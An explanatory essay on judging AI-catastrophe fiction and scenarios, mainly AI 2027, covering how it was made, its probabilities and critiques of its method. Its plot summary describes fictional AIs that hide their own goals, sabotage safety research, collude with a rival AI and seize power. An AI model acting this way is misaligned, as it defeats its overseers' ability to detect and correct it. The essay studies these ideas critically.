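# How to judge fiction and scenarios about AI catastrophe

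## The kinds of writing at issue, and how AI 2027 was made

Writing about AI catastrophe describes how artificial intelligence could harm a whole society or the human species. It includes novels and films, short stories on researchers' blogs, scenario papers from policy institutes, and "future histories" that narrate the coming years as though they had already happened. The best-known recent future history is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In it, AI systems overtake humans at every intellectual task by the end of 2027, and in one of its two endings they exterminate humanity in 2030.

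People who argue about a text like AI 2027 are often judging different things. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a "forecast scenario" and explained the phrase as, in essence, rigorously researched science fiction. AI 2027 itself gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". If its events never happen, it will have failed as a forecast but not as fiction, so a reader's verdict depends largely on which they take it to be.

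In this report, a scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold from the present to some outcome, with or without a stated probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen that has a stated probability or can be checked against events. Some texts are both scenarios and forecasts, but most fiction is neither.

### Five kinds of text

The simplest way to sort these texts is by what the writer claims about the future.

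Entertainment fiction makes no claim about what will happen. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep humanity asleep in a simulation, but nobody judges the film by whether or when this happens. Such fiction can still give researchers ideas, which is why AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run future of AI, keeps a list of relevant fiction. The list includes stories "intended as futurism" and others "intended as entertainment".

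Warning fiction is based on the claim that some danger is real, but its makers do not expect events to happen as they do in the story. *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, shows swarms of cheap drones that pick out their victims by face. The film-makers wanted governments to restrict autonomous weapons and were not predicting that particular massacre. On its project page *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, the institute says that storytelling strongly influences what people believe about technology, and that there are many warnings but few hopeful visions.

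Vignettes are short, concrete stories that test or illustrate an abstract view. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set out to collect "concrete plausible future histories", and the first purpose it listed was to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions. In a vignette, someone who believes that AI could cause extinction, or that some arrangement would keep it safe, has to write down who does what, and in which order. If they can't come up with a believable sequence, that counts against the view. The preface to *Stories*, a collection of AI fiction begun in 2023, gives a similar reason for writing fiction, which is that it "forces concreteness", including about how people or AIs would experience the future. One group of pieces in the collection, "AI autofiction", describes the world as a future AI might see it.

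Planning scenarios come in sets, and their writers claim only that each one is plausible, meaning that it could happen given what is known, not that it is likely. A typical set is the five scenarios that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote for policymakers in *Advanced AI*. The web version, Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, explains that the scenarios depend mainly on two variables: whether automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether a single actor or many competing ones control development. Each scenario then splits in two, which makes ten endings. Officials are meant to ask how a policy would fare in all of them rather than plan for only one. Part of the reason for this approach is distrust of prediction. Avin (2024), surveying ways to explore AI futures, notes that individual experts tend to predict badly, partly because of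 bias and partial perspectives, and finds workshops, scenarios and role-play more promising, provided they are realistic and draw on data.

Unlike planning scenarios, scenario forecasts are stories that their authors present as close to what they expect. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, wrote one called *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI from 2022 onwards. AI 2027 is its sequel.

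### What happens in AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Summary* outlines a story that opens in 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents become good at programming and then at AI research itself. Early in 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, and a commercial lead turns into an arms race. Over that year the AIs take over most of the company's research, and the newest of them, Agent-4, develops its own goals and sabotages the safety work that would expose them. Researchers notice, their memo leaks to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to choose between continuing to use Agent-4 and returning to a weaker model. In the race ending, they keep using Agent-4. The AI spreads through government and the armed forces, makes a sham peace with its equally disloyal Chinese counterpart, directs a huge build-up of robots and factories, and kills people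 with a bioweapon once it no longer needs them. In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning humans can read. The resulting superintelligence is loyal to the committee, which uses its power mostly well, and the United States makes a deal with the misaligned Chinese AI by giving it resources in deep space.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In AI 2027, OpenBrain writes a "Spec", a document of goals and rules for its models, but its engineers cannot install those goals directly. They can only reward behaviour that looks right to the graders. Graders reward honesty when they can check an answer, but when they can't, they reward a model just as much for seeming honest. AI 2027 describes misalignment developing in three stages. Agent-2 is mostly loyal and somewhat prone to flattery. Agent-3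 produces whatever looks good to its overseers but isn't plotting anything. The takeover story begins only with Agent-4, which understands that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them.

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write AI 2027, describes the dispute over the speed of takeoff in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Sceptics expect takeoff to last decades because a shortage of computing power will slow AI progress, and factory construction and regulation will slow automation. AI 2027 rejects the first claim, arguing that better researchers get more out of the same chips and that about half of the progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. Takeoff therefore lasts nine months in the scenario's race branch.

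| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress, against humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human programmer in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 4 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
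| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

*AI 2027* estimates the length of each step by taking the time human researchers alone would need and dividing it by the speed-up that AI provides. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained the method in August 2026 on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He gave an example from memory of a step that would take humans three years, which would take three fifths of a year at five times the speed. He said the weak point is that nobody quite knows how to ask an expert for the "human-only" figure. The published scenario treats it as plausible that AI progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

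### How the authors made it

Lifland says he wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Kokotajlo had been a governance researcher at OpenAI until that spring. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI hardware, worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts.

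The AI 2027 team drafted the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the text. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, eight to fourteen people spend four hours playing out events starting in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model. Most games end with superintelligence, though a few have ended in world war.

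Outsiders also read drafts. Over 100 people gave feedback according to the main page, and hundreds reviewed the text according to the project's own description. The reviewers who agreed to be named include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, but being named does not imply endorsement. A forecasting company, FutureSearch, supplied independent estimates. After publication, the project offered readers $100 for any error they found and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

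AI 2027 accompanies its story with five supplements, which forecast computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. As the reader scrolls, a panel beside the text updates figures such as company revenue and the share of American electricity that goes to AI. According to Lifland, only some of the forecasting came before the story. The team made the computing forecasts early and used them directly in the scenario. For the AIs' goals, the team listed hypotheses, turned the list into a supplement, and put the one they thought most likely into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They helped space out the milestones, but mainly explained reasoning the story already contained.

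By then the story was hard to change. Moving the key year from 2027 to 2028 would have meant reworking events throughout, so the authors kept 2027. They also kept a single dominant company, an assumption from early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. As publication approached, they could see other companies catching up, and Lifland now thinks they might have foreseen it. I think this is the most instructive part of his account, because they could have updated the assumption in a spreadsheet in an afternoon.

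Alexander, who volunteered part-time from October 2024, rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. The team credits him with "the fun parts of the story" and itself with the boring ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he takes no credit for the forecast and says that most of the writing was not his either. But Lifland thinks the rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

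### What the authors say it is for, and how likely they think it is

Lifland says the team wrote the scenario partly because people spoke loosely of an "AI takeover" without working out what one would look like. He also argues that a concrete account lets critics point to the step they reject and helps those who agree decide what to work on first. It reaches a wide audience too, because a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and people will read it to the end. Kokotajlo hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare, as he wrote in an introduction that a contributor named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, the team denies presenting a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true.

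By the classification above, the race ending of AI 2027 is a scenario forecast, while the slowdown ending works more like a vignette that tests whether a good outcome has a believable path. Lifland and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and asked what would most likely have to happen for humans to stay in control. Lifland says they wanted to show where success and failure diverge, and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. For a while they tried to write a good outcome that did not depend on solving alignment within a few months, but they could not make the geopolitics believable. The slowdown ending they published needs luck, and they do not offer it as a plan.

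Judging how likely a scenario is requires distinguishing between the mode and the median of a forecast. The mode is the most likely date, while the median is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in each of the next two years, and spreads the remaining 45 percent over the decades after that. Her mode is 2027 but her median is 2030, so she can say without contradiction that 2027 is the most likely year and that superhuman AI will probably not arrive in 2027.

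The AI 2027 team was in roughly this position. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing started and 2028 by publication, though 2027 remained the single year he thought most likely. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than the team's central guess but not one they would feel safe ruling out. Many readers still took the title as a plain prediction, and in November 2025 the project added a note to the main page explaining the distinction. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected press reports.

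*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, gives another reason why the most likely single story runs fast. Wars, crashes and sudden regulation could all delay AI, but each is unlikely, so a writer who picks the most probable event at every turn leaves them all out and ends up with a world that is too smooth. MIRI put loss of control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story, and the median at around 2030 or 2031. Lifland makes the same point with an example. If something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one such event is about two in three, if the months are independent. He thinks the team should perhaps have included more strangeness, but recognizes that critics would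 seize on whichever improbable event the team chose.

The details of AI 2027 are much less certain than its outline. On the large questions, such as whether the AIs turn out misaligned and how far governments get involved, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. For finer details, they had to pick one possibility among many. Lifland recalls, with some hesitation, that they gave the particular goals of their fictional AIs perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everybody, as happens in the story, below half, and says many of his co-authors were close to half when they wrote. The team is also less confident about later events. The forecast through 2026 extrapolates measured trends, and the team describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

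### The standards that compete

AI 2027 has several purposes, so readers can judge it in several ways. One test is whether it made people more alert to a real danger or merely frightened them. Readers who care about accuracy, which the authors say they aimed for, can grade the predictions as their dates pass. An official may ask whether the scenario improved any decision, which it can do even if it never comes true. A researcher may value what the authors learned by writing it, such as that they could not find a believable path to a slower and safer outcome. These standards can conflict within a single paragraph of the scenario. Alexander's rewriting improved its effect on readers but not its accuracy, and every added detail that makes the story easier to argue with also makes it less likely to be true.

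Some critics object to grading catastrophe stories at all. They see the stories as a social product, written by people in a particular industry and place who have their own fears and interests. They think the useful question is why this community tells this story now and who gains when others believe it.

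## The case for judging a story by its effect on readers

Many people who write about AI catastrophe want above all to make readers take the danger seriously, and they judge a story by whether it does. They argue that people rarely act on a risk they cannot picture. Someone can read a report on AI risk, agree with all of it and carry on as before. On this view, a story succeeds if it makes readers feel, remember and discuss a real danger.

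Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine." She thinks people need to imagine good futures too, and the institute has backed competitions for stories and television scripts in which AI turns out well.

In 2023 a team at the AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work together on AI safety projects, set out to write what it called failure stories. *Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, first mapped how an uncontrollable AI could lead to catastrophe. One story that followed was von Wendt's *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (2023), which is also a video. It begins with a network of open-source agents, close to the AI of its day. The agents copy themselves and try to improve to reach their goals, and they end up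 spreading like a virus. Stories like this can show someone who has never thought about losing control of AI what it might look like. They are not evidence that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably be uncontrollable, because the team assumed that from the start.

One reader who welcomed the project went further, arguing that novels, films and television had probably done more to alert people to nuclear war and asteroid impacts than think-tank reports or academic papers had. The reader added that a story can introduce an idea without being wholly accurate, and that dismissing one as "just science fiction" ignores science fiction's effect on the public. The reader gave no evidence for the comparison, but *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* (Dahlstrom, 2014) supports the weaker argument that most people get their science from mass media, which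 already favour stories, so researchers who refuse to tell stories leave others to tell them.

### How a story could persuade

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed the best-known account of how stories change minds. They call a reader's absorption in a story "transportation". The reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the events, and for a while she loses touch with some of what she knows about the real world. Green and Brock measured transportation by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative."

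Absorption matters because absorbed readers are less likely to question what they read. Someone reading an argument checks its claims against what she knows and thinks up objections. A story usually implies beliefs without stating them, and people read stories for entertainment, so they have fewer occasions to object. Green and Brock also draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort. A reader who wants to know what happens next is unlikely to stop and make that effort.

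Green and Brock tested whether absorbed readers were less critical by giving 69 students "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. Afterwards they asked the students to circle anything that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half between ten and eleven. This fits the theory that absorption makes readers less critical, but noticing passages that ring false could also make it harder for readers to become absorbed.

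Characters add to the effect. A sympathetic character can play the role that a credible speaker plays in a debate, and her beliefs and misfortunes then count for more with readers who like her. Green and Brock found that absorbed readers liked the characters more. They also suggest that an absorbing story resembles direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues argue that people judge how risky something is partly by how they feel about it, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic. A person who dreads nuclear power will tend to rate its risks high and its benefits low, although these are separate questions. When the researchers told people only that a technology had large benefits, people also rated its risks as lower. A catastrophe story would instead raise the perceived risk, because the reader's fear for the characters would become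 a fear of AI, which she would later treat as information about how dangerous AI is. Advocates can reasonably call this a correction, because nobody remembers an AI catastrophe and people may therefore fear one too little.

Green and Brock's best evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs comes from a gentler story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and refuse to kill each other. Some students read it normally. Others looked for words too hard for a fourth-grader as they read, which made them less absorbed. They agreed less with the story's ideas about loyalty and friendship, scoring 4.65 on a seven-point scale against 4.86 for those who read normally. Students who had read a different story, or none, scored 4.50. Reading the three-page story normally raised agreement by about a third of a point, at least for the few minutes before the students answered the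 questions. In a review of the later research, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily".

Labeling a story as fiction did little to reduce its effect on readers. In all four of their experiments, Green and Brock told some students that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. Both groups were equally absorbed, and their beliefs mostly did not differ. An official who dismisses a scenario as science fiction may therefore still be influenced by it. Changing the plot affected absorption much more. In a small comparison, Green and Brock replaced the murder at the mall with a clown blowing bubbles, and the average absorption score fell from about 74 to 62 out of 105. If disaster generally absorbs readers more than pleasant events do, writers who aim for effect have a reason to choose disaster regardless of how likely it is.

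### What Reagan took from two films

Advocates' favourite historical example is Ronald Reagan, who is supposed to have changed his mind about cyberattacks after seeing *WarGames* and about nuclear war after seeing *The Day After*. These stories helped inspire the AI Safety Camp project.

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications. The directive shows that policy changed, but it doesn't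 mention the film, so the link rests on Kaplan's account. If he is right, this is a very good example for the advocates, because a film led the president to ask about a weakness that specialists already knew about.

*The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, shows a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. The film made Reagan feel the danger, but his diary doesn't show that it changed his policy. He saw a tape six weeks before the broadcast, and in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October he wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He ended the entry by resolving to keep a deterrent and to see that nuclear war never happened, which was already his position. In a second entry, written two days before the broadcast, he called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to continue with what his government was doing. Gizmodo, which found both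 entries, concludes that he thought the film vindicated his tough policy towards the Soviet Union. *The Day After/Awesome*, a page on the fan wiki All The Tropes, nevertheless credits the film with a major role in world nuclear policy.

There is also a popular story that Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting him with a part in the later arms agreement with Moscow, but Meyer has called the telegram a myth. Reagan became much more willing to negotiate in the following years, and the film may have contributed, but his diary entries on the film record a strong feeling and no change of policy. Fear of nuclear war could lead someone to support disarmament or to support building more missiles, and Reagan interpreted his own fear through what he already believed. Officials frightened by a story about AI will probably do the same, so one may want to stop building it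 while another may want to build it before China does.

### Slaughterbots

A film can also frighten people about something that would not happen the way it shows. Paul Scharre made this complaint about *Slaughterbots*, the Future of Life Institute's drone film. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released it in November 2017, to coincide with United Nations meetings on the subject. Within weeks it had more than two million views and had prompted dozens of news stories.

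Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, was unusually well placed to criticize the film *Slaughterbots*. *Don't fear the robopocalypse* (Crowder, 2018) notes that he had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017), he granted that the film "works great" as propaganda but said it failed miserably as an argument for a ban. He thought its polished production helped to hide leaps of logic. Green and Brock would expect this, since absorbed viewers notice fewer false notes.

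He did not dispute the technology. As Mind Matters (2018) reported, Scharre accepted that it existed and objected to four assumptions about how people would use it and respond to it:

- governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody would have an effective defence against them;
- governments would be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
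- terrorists would be capable of large, coordinated attacks.

He called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The film's massacres depend on all of them, and a viewer can't consider them one at a time while watching drones chase students through a lecture hall.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who appears at the end of the film, published a reply with three co-authors. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces passages in which they argue that the danger follows from autonomy itself. If a weapon needs no human to supervise it, a few people can launch as many as they can get, which makes it a potential weapon of mass destruction whatever its makers intended. They also point out that the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production. Russell (2022) added that all the components of an autonomous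 weapon had existed by 2015. He recalled that around that time arms-control campaigners were talking about 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops".

The reply is strongest on scale, where it explains how a small group could carry out a large attack. The point about components is a weaker answer to Scharre, who had already conceded it. The Switchblade example falls in between. It shows that governments will mass-produce small lethal drones, but a soldier guides the Switchblade to its target, and armies buy it for use against other soldiers.

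Later events have not fully supported either side. Three years after the film, a commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and that their short range would limit an attack. But cheap drones have since transformed war. Another forum post, *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, attributes 80 percent of the casualties in Ukraine to drone strikes and puts the price of an explosive drone at about $500. The film was right that small, cheap drones would kill many people. So far, however, armies on a front line have done most of the killing, and no terrorist group is known to have carried out a massacre like the ones in the film.

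The film drew a lot of attention to the subject, but the UN meetings ended without governments agreeing on anything.

### When it is right to persuade by story

A story that has its intended effect on readers may still be a wrong way to treat them. In *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, Dahlstrom and Ho (2012) advise anyone who wants to use a story in a science policy dispute to ask what the story is for, what kinds of accuracy it needs, and whether to tell one at all.

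A story can aim at comprehension or at persuasion. A writer who wants readers to understand a dispute will show how one event causes another, perhaps through characters on several sides, and let readers make up their own minds. A writer who wants to persuade them will choose events that favour one side and narrate those events through a character who holds the preferred view or comes to accept it. Dahlstrom and Ho argue that stories persuade much less once the audience notices the attempt, whereas readers who know that a story is trying to explain something understand it just as well. They therefore find comprehension easy to justify, but question whether it is ethical to use a technique that must stay hidden to work. *Slaughterbots* is a borderline case because it opens as a fake product launch, and Russell appears only at the end to explain its purpose, after the film has had its effect.

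They don't rule out persuasion altogether. They borrow a distinction from Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, between tornado politics and abortion politics. When a tornado approaches, everybody wants to escape and only needs to know how. On abortion, people disagree about values, and no scientific finding can settle the matter. Persuasion is easier to defend in the tornado case. AI catastrophe resembles a tornado in that hardly anyone wants to go extinct. But people in a tornado's path agree that it is coming, while people disagree about whether the danger from AI is real and how much progress or national advantage to give up to avoid it. A writer who persuades readers covertly is deciding those questions for them.

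Dahlstrom and Ho defend fiction on grounds of accuracy. Readers may learn more about life after sea levels have risen from a made-up account of it than from a true story about the coast today. Writers about AI catastrophe can use the same defence, since they have no true story to tell. But Dahlstrom and Ho also ask whether the example is representative. A story about an unvaccinated person who catches polio may be correct in every detail and still mislead, because most people who skip the vaccine will not catch polio. The writer of that story can look up the rate, but nobody has a rate for AI takeovers, so a reader has little to weigh against the one case she has just read. The two endings of AI 2027 partly address this by giving her a second case.

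Scientists give up a powerful tool if they refuse to tell stories while campaigners on the other side do, and Dahlstrom and Ho suggest that refusing may itself be unethical. They leave open which moral theory should decide. A utilitarian would allow manipulation that does more good than harm, while a follower of Kant would never allow it. For a story about AI, the utilitarian defence works only if the danger is real and the story makes people respond to it sensibly, and a writer can't establish either by measuring how moved the audience was.

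### Which of these criteria a false story can meet

By this standard, a good catastrophe story absorbs readers and makes them feel the danger, and they remember it and talk about it. Afterwards, they should be able to explain how the catastrophe came about and be more inclined to do something that would help. Dahlstrom and Ho's concern about hidden persuasion suggests that the story should also work on readers who know what the writer wanted from them.

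A false story can absorb and frighten people and stay with them for years. Dahlstrom and Ho give the example of parents who say their child developed autism just after a vaccination. Scientists have repeatedly looked for a link and found none, but the story has persuaded many people the studies did not reach. Even a true story can leave readers with a false belief. In Green and Brock's experiments, readers who were absorbed in "Murder at the Mall" thought fatal stabbings were more common than other readers did, although a single murder is almost no evidence about the rate.

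The Terminator films are the most awkward example for people who want to warn about AI. Hardly any story about AI has been more memorable or more widely discussed, and Javorsky complains that when her institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. She thinks the image misleads people into expecting malice, which real AI systems don't have. Anyone who has seen the films can explain how their catastrophe happens, so a false story can also pass the test of comprehension. It can pass the test of openness too, if the writer sincerely believes it and hides nothing.

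A false story is unlikely to prompt a helpful response from readers except by luck, though the other demands are easier to meet. But to know whether a response would help, we have to find out whether the danger is real and how it would arise, and readers' reactions don't show that.

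## The case for judging a story by its accuracy

To decide whether a catastrophe story should change her mind, a reader has to find out whether it is right. Some of the people who insist on this most firmly fear AI themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, published two essays in autumn 2007 on how stories mislead people about the future. He wanted people to stop basing their idea of AI on films.

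### Stories as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky reports that when he raises the subject of advanced AI, the first reply mentions *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. The people who answer this way treat the films as something like history from another planet, not as prophecies. They point out that a very smart AI caused a nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they could learn from that case. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers would not raise intelligence much, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that the hardware had never existed. The novel is evidence only of what Vinge chose to write, and his reasons may have had nothing to do with what he expected to happen.

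Plots have to entertain, which biases what they show. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more likely than a robot war that the heroes win, but it would make a dull film. A careful reader can allow for this bias, but it is harder to allow for the fact that a story cannot express uncertainty. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship with a 30 percent chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20 percent chance of carrying a crowbar and a 45 percent chance of carrying a black discus. Nobody could enjoy a whole novel like that, so a novelist picks one weapon, then one result of the fight, and so on.

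AI 2027 deals with this by putting the uncertainty in its supplements, which give a range of dates for the main milestones. The narrative follows a single path through those milestones, so someone who reads only the narrative doesn't see the range.

Stories also influence which possibilities people discuss. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the work in answering a hard question is finding the right possibility among a huge number, rather than checking it afterwards. He measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. If a claim needs 100 bits, someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped about 98 of them. The conversation then turns to robot armies and who would win, instead of what kinds of mind an AI could have.

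### The conjunction rule

The other essay, *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007), starts from the conjunction rule of probability, which says that several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). Each detail a writer adds to a scenario therefore lowers its probability or at best leaves it unchanged, even when the detail makes the scenario more convincing.

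Take a story of AI takeover in eight steps:

1. Companies automate programming.
2. They automate the rest of AI research.
3. The resulting systems surpass humans.
4. The systems acquire goals of their own.
5. They hide those goals.
6. The staff who notice fail to stop them.
7. Governments hand over power.
8. The AIs use that power against people.

Suppose a story has eight steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these chances gives a probability of 64 percent after two steps, 41 percent after four and about 17 percent for the whole story. The odds are almost five to one against the story, even though every step is likely.

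It matters that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, because in a good story those steps make the later ones more likely. Governments may be very unlikely to hand power to an AI today, but quite likely to do it once AI outperforms their officials at everything. Multiplying the probabilities as they stand today gives a result that is far too low.

Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong by averaging the plausibility of a story's details, so that a plausible detail makes up for an implausible one. He wants them to add up the improbabilities instead, measured in bits. An even chance counts as one bit and a one-in-sixteen chance as four, so together they make five bits, or one chance in 32. *Burdensome Details* advises readers to ask of each detail how anyone knows it. In one of its examples, a futurist describes a slide into nanotechnological war that starts when China refuses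 to honour an arms-control agreement. A reader can ask how the futurist knows it will be China, and can ask the same of AI 2027, where China steals the best American model early in 2027. Evidence that coding agents are improving quickly supports the opening of that story, but not the theft or the goals of Agent-4.

### Many stories can reach the same outcome

The conjunction rule limits the probability of a story, but the outcome can be much more probable than any one story about it. Suppose the eight-step takeover has a 17 percent chance, and three other stories that end in takeover have chances of 10, 8 and 5 percent. If at most one of the four can happen, the chance of a takeover is at least 40 percent, even though each story is probably false. *Burdensome Details* applies the same reasoning to a break in relations between Washington and Moscow. Yudkowsky writes that forecasters should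 have considered a break "for any reason", not only one that followed an invasion of Poland.

Lifland makes a similar argument about AI 2027. He told AXRP that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, the result is "overdetermined", and that the bioweapon is just the mechanism the team chose. A critic who shows that the bioweapon wouldn't work has ruled out one ending, but not the loss of control that precedes it.

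Readers of Yudkowsky's essay defended detailed stories in other ways. One reader, Richard, wrote that people who write detailed scenarios usually mean "something like this will happen". He said that *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but that it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who struggle with abstractions. He admitted that some of those people will mistake the details for the claim. Another reader, Nick Tarleton, pointed out that a detail can be informative. A forecaster who has never thought of an invasion of Poland may reasonably raise her estimate of a diplomatic break once someone mentions the invasion. This is a good defence of vignettes, because they can show readers a possible course of events they had overlooked.

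The argument from many routes has two weaknesses, however. First, different routes often share a step. If all four takeover stories need AIs with goals of their own, and that is half as likely as their writers assumed, their combined probability drops from 40 percent to 20. A critic will therefore usually achieve more by attacking a step that all the routes share than by attacking the most colourful detail. Second, there are many routes to a good outcome too, so a writer who lists only the disasters has not shown that disaster is likely.

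### Why the likeliest story is too calm

A story can be misleading even when every step in it is the most likely one. Lifland's shock, which has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, is an example. Over 24 months, the chance of no shock is 0.97 to the 24th power, or about 48 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 52 percent. But a writer who wants to include the shock has to choose a month, and a story with exactly one shock, in March of the second year, has a probability of about 1.5 percent. The story with no shock is about 32 times as likely as that one, though it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

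The real world has several kinds of shock, such as wars and financial crashes. If five independent kinds each have a 3 percent chance of happening in any month, the chance of two completely calm years is below 3 percent. The calm story is still more probable than any other single sequence of events. If a writer instead chose each month's shocks at random using those odds, the story would include three or four on average. Nearly all of them would differ from the shocks that actually happened, but the story would contain about the right amount of trouble.

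MIRI's essay on AI 2027, which gives its author's opinion and not the institute's, adds that shocks don't cancel out. A hardware breakthrough could speed AI up somewhat, but a war or strict regulation could slow it down far more. The essay compares AI 2027's method to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time, which is how people end up with schedules they can't keep. It predicts that readers will look back and call the scenario too fast because some unlikely event happened, and says a more visible warning of this in AI 2027 would have been better.

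### Criticisms of AI 2027 as a forecast

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls AI 2027 very effective as fiction but unconvincing as a forecast. He argues that it uses narrative technique in place of argument, and that the plot tends to move on just when an explanation is due. The story presents five AI systems, each much stronger than the last, and Marcus finds no real explanation of how anyone gets from one to the next. Agent-2 improves by training day and night on synthetic data, meaning examples generated by AI systems. That works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to check a synthetic example about the effects of a tariff. When Agent-3 arrives, the story describes the President's briefing instead of how the system works. AI 2027 does name some techniques, including one that lets a model think in a private code richer than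 words, but Marcus regards these as names for breakthroughs that nobody has made.

He then supposes that the story needs eight independent conditions, generously gives each a 5 percent chance, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. This is the weakest part of his essay. He made up the 5 percent for the sake of argument, and with 80 percent the result would be 17 percent, about four billion times as high. He also treats the conditions as independent, which ignores how much each one would help the next. And he calculates the probability of the entire plot, including a final scene in which the AI keeps tame humanlike creatures in offices, while people who worry about AI want to know the chance of losing control by any route.

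His reading of the supplements is more damaging. AI 2027 published three forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Only one gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2027, and all three allowed for a much later date. The plot also depends on much more than a superhuman coder. Lifland points out that any detailed scenario will contain unlikely details, but this doesn't answer the complaint that the story gives no mechanism.

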